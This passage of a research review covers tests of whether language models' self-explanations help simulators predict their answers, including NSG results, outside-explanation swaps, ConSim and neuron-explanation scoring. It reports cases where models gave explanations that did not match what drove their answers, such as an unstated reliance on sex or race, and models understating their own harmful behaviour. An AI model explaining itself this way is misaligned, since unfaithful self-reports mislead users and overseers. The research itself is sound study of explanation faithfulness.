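If the simulator's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 with the explanation, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, so the explanation removed a third of the errors. A score of 1 means the simulator made no errors with the explanation, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

The experiment has four steps.

1. The target reads a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives a yes-or-no answer and an explanation, in random order.
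2. The researchers pick a second case that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. A simulator sees both cases and the target's answer to the first. It predicts the answer to the second, without the explanation and then with it.
4. The target answers the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

Six of the seven datasets are tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The researchers turned these into short descriptions. Both cases in a pair are real rows of the table, which avoids the impossible combinations that an earlier method produced, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars, built by a separate procedure. Each dataset supplied 1,000 of the 7,000 pairs. The targets were 18 language models from five families, and five language models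 served as simulators.

Explanations helped for every target. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives results for some targets, averaged over the simulators. The last column is the share of cases in which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
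|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models explained themselves worse, but among the larger ones size made no clear difference. The subject mattered more, with the NSG averaging 42.8% across all targets on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning that simulators predicted the model less accurately with its explanations than without them.

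No explanation could have reached 100%, because the targets sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the targets repeatedly and estimated a ceiling of about 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

The score also depends on how easy an explanation is to use. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users averaged 135 words and scored higher than the reasoning traces, the step-by-step text the models produce before answering, which averaged 722 words. If the traces were closer to how the models reached their answers, as one might expect, then the more faithful text scored lower because it was harder to use.

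### Explanations that misled every simulator

For the ten targets with published figures, all five simulators were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. In one such case, a self-driving car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 kept it on course, explaining that a car should generally not swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that staying on course would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar explanation.

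In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and named her occupation as the main reason. It predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but at least one of them mattered. Because both changed at once, this pair of cases doesn't show which. Changing one at a time would take two more queries.

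These rates only approximate the share of explanations that caused an error. They include any case where all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. They also include cases where the target gave an inconsistent answer.

### Replacing the explanation with another model's

Even a large gain does not show that a model has special knowledge of itself. A sensible account of heart disease might help a simulator predict any competent model's diagnosis, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each target's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. They also excluded simulators from either model's family.

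The table shows the results. The last column divides the NSG from the outside explanations by the NSG from the target's own.

| Target family | Own explanation | Outside explanation | Difference, in points | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
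| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

The target's own explanation did better than the outside explanations in every family, and the differences are statistically significant. But the outside explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the 4.3-point difference applies only to the roughly 28% of predictions that were wrong without an explanation, so it amounts to about one more correct prediction in every 80.

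The difference was larger in a follow-up that exchanged explanations only between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Explanations from the other model gave 72% to 90% of the gain, depending on the target model and how much reasoning it did.

Two models can give the same output but depend on different features, as with the postcode and income rules in the earlier example. An outside explanation can therefore miss what a model's prediction depended on. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to her short time at the company, and Claude to low pay for someone of her age and education. When she instead had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's second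 answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other's.

Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning trace that some models write before they answer. A model can draw on its trace when it explains itself, but the outside model never sees it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, in which a model must report its own state better than another model with the same external information. The researchers could have given the outside model the trace where they had access to it. The trace can't account for the whole advantage, though, because the Gemma models don't produce one and still explained themselves slightly better.

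### Why outside explanations do so well

The outside model had no evidence about the target. It read the case and explained its own answer, and the researchers used that explanation because the answer matched the target's. The explanation therefore fails the replacement test, yet it produced about nine tenths of the gain.

One reading is that these models reason alike. They learned from much of the same text, and they probably all associate chest pain with heart disease and short tenure with leaving a job. Requiring both models to give the same answer also selects the cases where their reasons are most likely to match. On this reading, many of the outside explanations are true of the target, but only because the target resembles the model that wrote them. They would be much less useful for a target that had learned something unusual, such as diagnosing heart disease from the wording of the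 question.

Another possible interpretation is that any sensible rationale would improve the score. Without an explanation, the simulators predicted too often that the target would change its answer. When the target had kept its answer, the simulator Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. Seeing several good reasons for the first answer may simply have made the simulator more likely to predict it again.

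This effect could explain that simulator's entire 11.9-point gain in accuracy. If the target kept its answer on 65% of the pairs, the drop in false changes would contribute 0.65 × 18.4, or about 12 points. The published tables don't give the actual share, but 65% seems plausible for cases that differ in at most two features.

Both readings may be partly right. To help separate them, researchers could train a target model to rely on a feature that most models ignore, then give the simulators explanations from ordinary models. If those explanations still produced most of the usual gain, the gain would reflect something other than information about the target. If the gain disappeared, similarity between models would be the better explanation.

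### Could an outside method match the target's own explanation?

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge gives an advantage that external explanation methods "cannot replicate". Their experiment doesn't show this, because it included no external method that queries the target on altered cases, as LIME or an agent like the one that audited the stroke models would have done. The tables have only 8 to 13 features, each with a few possible values, so a few dozen queries would show what happens when any one feature changes. For the employee, one query that changed only her time at the company would probably have revealed why GPT-5.2 expected her to leave.

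The experiment supports the claim that a model's own explanation is slightly more informative than one from an outside model that has learned nothing about the target. The paper also makes a broader claim, that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. That can't be right for anything the NSG measures, because an explanation gains credit only by helping to predict the target's outputs, and anyone who can query the target can observe those outputs directly.

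Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did include an external method. Three target language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. The method, MExGen, alters parts of the passage, measures how the target's output changes and picks out the most influential sentence or words. A simulator, GPT-5 mini, then predicted the target's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

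| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Same evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Target's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Target's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The measured sentence was three to five times as useful as the explanation the target wrote after answering, which is direct evidence that an external method can beat a self-explanation. The target's step-by-step reasoning did better than either. However, in the printed examples the reasoning covers exactly what the new question is about, so some of its advantage may come from nearly giving away the answer.

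In the third row, GPT-4o mini acted as a translator. It received the selected evidence with an instruction to add nothing, and wrote a sentence that was more fluent but much less useful to the simulator.

Hong and Roth also tested whether one model's reasoning helps the simulator predict other models. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the simulator was predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning helps mostly by providing information about the passage and the question, and less by providing information specific to the model.

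Access to a target's internal states doesn't guarantee better predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. Giving it tools that describe the target's internal states in words didn't improve its predictions, for any of the three kinds tested. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. One tool produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers excluded tools that could alter the prompt and rerun the target, since those would have revealed the answer.

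### Models that predict their own answers

Mayne and colleagues took the idea of comparing a model with an outsider from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). That study tested predictions rather than explanations, and gave the outsider much more information than Mayne and colleagues did. The researchers trained a model on 30,000 examples of facts about its own answers, and a second model on the same facts about the first. Both models then answered questions from datasets that were not in the training data, without writing out any reasoning. A typical question asked what the second character of the first model's response to a prompt would be, or whether that model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

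| Target | Predicted by Llama 3.1 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, by 13 to 17 points. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On questions where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they hadn't trained it on facts about the new behaviour.

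Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then reporting its second character. This would explain why the method failed for long outputs, such as a film review whose sentiment the model had to predict. The advantage also disappeared when a model had to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, which is closer to explaining its behavior. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

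Even when a model simulates itself successfully, it produces only an output, without the reason for it. To find the reason, the model would have to simulate its answers to several altered versions of the case and compare them.

Later work disputes what a model's advantage in predicting itself shows. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better simply because the two models had different training data or tend to learn different things. Binder and colleagues partly addressed this by testing each pair in both directions, which rules out one model simply being a better predictor but doesn't rule out an effect of similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research finding that models predict similar models better, and that being the same model gives no further advantage.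 This fits the earlier result that Llama-3-8B described the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) pose the broadest challenge in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 language models showed certain behaviors in nine evaluations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured these rates separately for many school and university subjects, then asked the models to predict them and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

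| What the simulator predicted from | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, from its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same measurements | 0.28 |
| The model itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
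| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. An outside model with the same record did better than the model itself, which is further reason to think that outsiders can match self-knowledge once they have some evidence. When asked about themselves, the models consistently reported less harmful behaviour than they predicted for a generic agent.

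These results don't contradict the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found. Mayne and colleagues had models explain an answer they had just given, while Blandfort and Pawar had models forecast how often they would do something. But both studies suggest that most of what a language model writes about itself would be about as true of other language models.

### Other questions, readers and tasks

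The size of the gain depends heavily on who is predicting and what they are predicting. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), used yes-or-no questions like those of Chen and colleagues and varied the method for making follow-up questions. A language model wrote some of them, and others followed a fixed recipe, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, changing "all" to "some" or adding background facts. Self-explanations helped both human participants and language models predict the target, but no recipe gave the largest gain in every case.

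The gain from reading explanations was about 0.30 for the weaker of two language models used as simulators and 0.15 for the stronger, which predicted more answers correctly without help. On questions with added background facts, the stronger model's accuracy before reading any explanation was 0.63, compared with 0.41 for the weaker one. Explanations written after the answer helped as much as step-by-step reasoning, unlike in Hong and Roth's later study.

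The normalised gain still depends on the simulator's strength. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Two NSGs are therefore comparable only if the simulators and questions are the same. The main result also depends on which questions are used. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below their averages on the seven datasets.

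All of these tests need a short answer that a simulator can get right or wrong. When the target writes a paragraph, nobody can predict the exact words. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, instead split an explanation into small pieces and check whether each one appears in the new output. If GPT-4 Turbo explains that its summary of a news story includes the key event and any quotations, its summary of another story with those elements should include them too. Their precision score is the share of these expected pieces that appear.

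Human annotators put precision at 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues think the test may suit tasks that rely on a general skill better than those that rely on specific knowledge. A rule for summarising applies to almost any article, whereas advice about a runny nose depends on the patient's details. The medical scores are also less certain, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the summary explanations.

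Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. The study has no comparison to show how much the explanation contributed to the high score for summaries, a weakness that the NSG corrects.

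## When the simulator does not need the explanation

A language model can often predict a classifier's output without an explanation. If it reads a film review and decides that the review is positive, it has probably also predicted the output of any decent sentiment classifier, without using any information about that classifier.

### The ConSim protocol

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *ConSim*, where they used language models as simulators to compare concept-based explanations. A concept here is a direction in the target model's internal states, described by the words that activate it most. The targets were text classifiers built from DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3 8B. One of them predicted a person's occupation from a short biography. One of its concepts was described by the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and the explanation listed it as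 important for the class "dentist".

Each experiment has three phases.

1. Initial phase. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. Learning phase. It reads 20 texts with the target's predictions and, in some conditions, the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
3. Evaluation phase. It predicts the target's outputs on 20 new texts, with no explanations of those outputs, because they could give away the answers.

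The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the target had classified 20 correctly and 20 wrongly, then divided them at random between the last two phases. In an ordinary sample, an accurate target would make few errors, so a simulator could score highly just by classifying the texts correctly.

The explanations made no significant difference when the prompt contained the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that the main simulator, GPT-4o mini, was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it began "You are a classifier" and asked for a class for each text without mentioning the model whose predictions GPT-4o mini was supposed to reproduce. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

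### Scoring 0.7 without information about the target

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), a partly different team, then examined the protocol itself in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six datasets of film reviews, news stories, biographies and messages expressing emotions, with one target classifier for each dataset. The simulators were Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B.

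They also tested written rationales and LIME's word attributions as explanations. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote the rationales for the classifiers' predictions, so the rationales are probably simulated explanations. The table shows what each prompt contained.

| Prompt | Task and class names | General explanation of the target | 20 texts with the target's predictions | Explanation of each of those predictions |
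|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Yes | – | – | – |
| B2 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| C1 | Yes | Concepts | – | – |
| C2 | Yes | Concepts | Yes | – |
| C3 | Yes | Concepts | Yes | Concepts |
| A | Yes | – | Yes | LIME attributions |
| R | Yes | – | Yes | Rationales |

B1 and B2 are the baselines. The researchers compared C1 with B1 and the other four explanation prompts with B2.

Let a be the share of the target's correct predictions that the simulator matches, and b the share of its errors that the simulator matches. On average, half of the test cases are errors, so the expected score is

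score = (a + b) / 2.

A simulator that always gives the correct label matches all of the target's correct predictions (a = 1) and none of its errors (b = 0), so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator with a = 1 has to match 40% of the target's errors, and one with a = 0.9 has to match 50%.

The B1 prompt contains no information about the target. With it, simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets and matched at least 40% of the target's errors.

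A simulator that answered every question correctly would score only 0.5, so to get this result the simulators must have given many of the same wrong answers as the target. One possible reason is that some texts would mislead almost any reader. For example, a surgeon's biography that mentions a clinic but no operations looks like a physician's. Some of the datasets' labels may also be wrong, so that the target and the simulator both give the sensible answer but the protocol counts it as the target's error. Some matches may also be due to chance. For the biographies, the researchers used groups of three occupations that the target tends to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, so a simulator that also confuses them will sometimes pick the same wrong one.

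The scores don't show how much each of these contributed. Whatever the cause, a simulator that shares the target's errors does predict the target, but its score is not evidence that an explanation helped.

The results for IMDB film reviews were different. With B1 and C1, every simulator gave the correct sentiment for more than 90% of the reviews, but across all the prompts the simulators agreed with the target only 45% to 53% of the time. This is expected of simulators that solve a two-class task and share few of the target's errors. A simulator that is right about 95% of the reviews, whether or not the target is, matches 95% of the target's correct predictions and 5% of its errors, which average to a score of 0.5.

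### Small gains from explanations

For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average scores for the different prompts were mostly between 0.64 and 0.68. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points to the matching baseline. LIME's attributions made a significant difference only for Qwen, and rationales did not reliably help any of the three models. Llama, the weakest simulator, did worse with every kind of explanation.

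A rise from 0.65 to 0.67 removes about 6% of a simulator's errors. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations removed about a third of the errors for most of the larger targets. But the simulators and tasks were different, and each explanation in their experiment concerned a case almost identical to the one the simulator had to predict.

Individual predictions also changed little. Any two prompts led to the same answer in 77% to 90% of cases, even when one was B1. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 agreed with each other on about 85% of their predictions.

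The content of the concepts seemed to matter little. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the leading concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", and marked it as supporting that class. Another method's leading concept had the words "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and counted against the class. Simulators averaged 0.712 with either method. They may have ignored both descriptions, or both may have helped equally. The second description may still be accurate, since a classifier could well treat academic words as evidence against "dentist".

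Under Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis, a simulator's predictions depend mostly on its prior knowledge of the task, and explanations change them only slightly. Alternatively, the explanations may have contained little useful information. The researchers think a shared flaw in the protocol is more plausible than separate failures by three kinds of explanation, but they accept that their evidence doesn't rule out that simulators sometimes use explanations.

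The clearest gains were on GoEmotions, where the classes included "anger", "annoyance" and "neutral". The simulators did worse on these classes without explanations, and the target model had an F1 score of only 0.541. This fits the hypothesis, because a simulator needs the explanation more when it can't easily solve the task. It also makes more errors on such a task, which leaves more for any useful explanation to correct.

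### Telling the simulator to imitate the target

The simulators might have solved the task only because the researchers had asked for just a class label. To test this, Poché and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B that it was simulating a text classifier and should reproduce its output "even when you would otherwise disagree". Agreement with the target generally fell, although the texts, predictions and explanations were unchanged.

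They don't establish why, but one possible reason is that the simulator has no information about where the target makes mistakes. Suppose the simulator's own answers match the target's in 65 of 100 cases. If it changes ten answers at random to allow for the target's mistakes, it will on average lose 6.5 matches and gain at most 3.5.

An instruction to imitate a target therefore doesn't supply any information about the target, and neither does an instruction to explain one. A user who asks a language model why a certain classifier declined a loan hasn't told it what the decision depended on. The language model then has to rely on its own view of the task, much as the zero-shot explainers in the credit study apparently relied on general beliefs about lending.

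Any reasons the simulator gave with the B1 prompt would fail the replacement test, because nothing in that prompt depends on the target. A high simulatability score would not make those reasons better grounded.

The 20 texts in B2 do contain information about the target, because they come with its predictions. But adding them made little difference to the scores, so supplying evidence doesn't guarantee that a simulator will use it.

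### Why hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem

Replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0" prevents the simulator from answering from the class names. With B1, it should then do no better than chance, because nothing in the prompt shows what each label means. The simulator can learn this only from the examples or the explanations.

Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can score well just by revealing what the labels mean. In their "classes-as-concepts" baseline, each concept is the name of a class. The explanation for Class_0 is "surgeon", which contains no information about how the target recognises surgeons.

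With real class names, this baseline scored within 0.002 of no explanation. With hidden names, it beat the best other method by 0.022 and no explanation by 0.138. Removing the class names from the explanations would not be enough to hide them, because words such as "tooth" and "dental" would still reveal which label means "dentist". The concepts in the original ConSim study contained many such words, so part of their benefit with hidden names probably came from revealing what the labels meant.

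Such a clue is especially valuable because of how the learning examples were sampled. In the original study, the biographies covered ten occupations, so the 20 learning examples included about two for each. The target got around half of these examples wrong. A simulator would have trouble working out ten hidden labels from so few reliable examples, but an explanation could reveal them all at once.

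Researchers had already met a related form of leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that a simulator can succeed without learning anything useful from an explanation in two ways. It may be able to guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may simply state the output. To correct for both, they record whether the simulator can predict each output from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation is "leaking". They then calculate

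LAS = ½(G₁ + G₀).

G₁ is the average gain in accuracy from adding a leaking explanation to the input, and G₀ is the same average for the other explanations. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, so G₁ is 0.30. For the other ten, it falls from 60% to 50%, so G₀ is −0.10. The overall gain is 0.26, but LAS is only 0.10.

The researchers trained T5 models to answer multiple-choice questions that need common sense and to explain their answers. They trained another T5 model as the simulator. The table also includes explanations that people wrote for the correct answers.

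| Source of explanations | Simulator's accuracy with input and explanation | LAS, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that writes a reason for every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model that writes one explanation, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model that answers, then explains that answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model that answers and explains separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

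The model that explained its answer afterwards had the highest simulator accuracy, but its LAS was not significantly different from zero. Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, because good explanations often imply the answer. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked, as did about 97% on a second task about whether one sentence follows from another. A weakness of LAS is that it weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally as groups, so on the second task the 3% that don't leak determine half the score.

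LAS would probably miss the leakage in the classes-as-concepts baseline. Knowing that Class_0 means "surgeon" doesn't reveal the occupation in any particular biography, so the simulator could not predict the output from the explanation alone. Detecting that the explanation reveals what all the labels mean takes a separate baseline.

### Recommendations for automated tests

Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline whenever the class names are hidden. They also advise including more of the target's errors in the sample. If the target gets a share q of the test cases wrong, a simulator that always gives the correct label scores 1 − q, so it would score 0.2 on a sample with 80% errors. Adding errors wouldn't remove the advantage of a simulator that happens to share the target's errors, so a baseline like B1 is still necessary. Reporting agreement separately for the target's correct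 predictions and its errors would also help.

They also recommend using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting the results for each. They suggest repeating the tests on enough samples to get stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance. They favour new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it learned in training.

The last point matters because the simulators had almost certainly seen similar tasks in training, and perhaps the datasets themselves. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one.

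### Simulating neurons

Researchers use simulators to test explanations of a network's parts as well as its decisions. A neuron is one unit of a neural network, and its activation is a number that changes with each token, or piece of text, the network reads. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". It then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

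According to OpenAI's summary, the researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also cautioned that even a high-scoring description only describes a correlation between text and activation, without showing what the neuron does to the network's output.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing words that fitted each description and looked for other words that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the examples that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its description. The neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

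These errors did not show up in the scores because each score came from just ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". Few random excerpts contain "2001", so the description will usually get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half the words it names.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with the right year. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect. But the researchers found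 no task on which changing a single neuron controlled the answer, so part of the problem may be that one neuron is too small a unit to explain.

These figures come from GPT-4's work on a 2019 model. Many researchers have since moved from neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders find, which are directions in a network's internal states. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced ways to score descriptions of these features with less compute. In one, called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

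Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that descriptions of features from networks with random weights often scored about as well as those from trained networks. The random networks' features tended to activate on only one or a few different tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Such a description may be correct, but a high score doesn't show that the network learned anything.

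The test data can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The software usually cuts each example so that the feature's strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the software had marked, but a rule that relies less on the reconstruction, because it only counts the marks, reached 0.969.

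Chen applied a similar rule to 400 neurons from the work by Bills and colleagues, whose files list the five most strongly activating excerpts first. The rule predicts activity on those five excerpts and nowhere else. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although Chen chose the rule after looking at the data.

The language models may not have used these clues, since they rarely made the same mistake as the middle-token rule in the few fuzzing examples where it was wrong. Chen also tested descriptions on ordinary text cut at random positions, which removes the clue from the middle token. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 and 0.019. Both simulators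 were clearly using the descriptions. Chen recommends publishing every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the descriptions.
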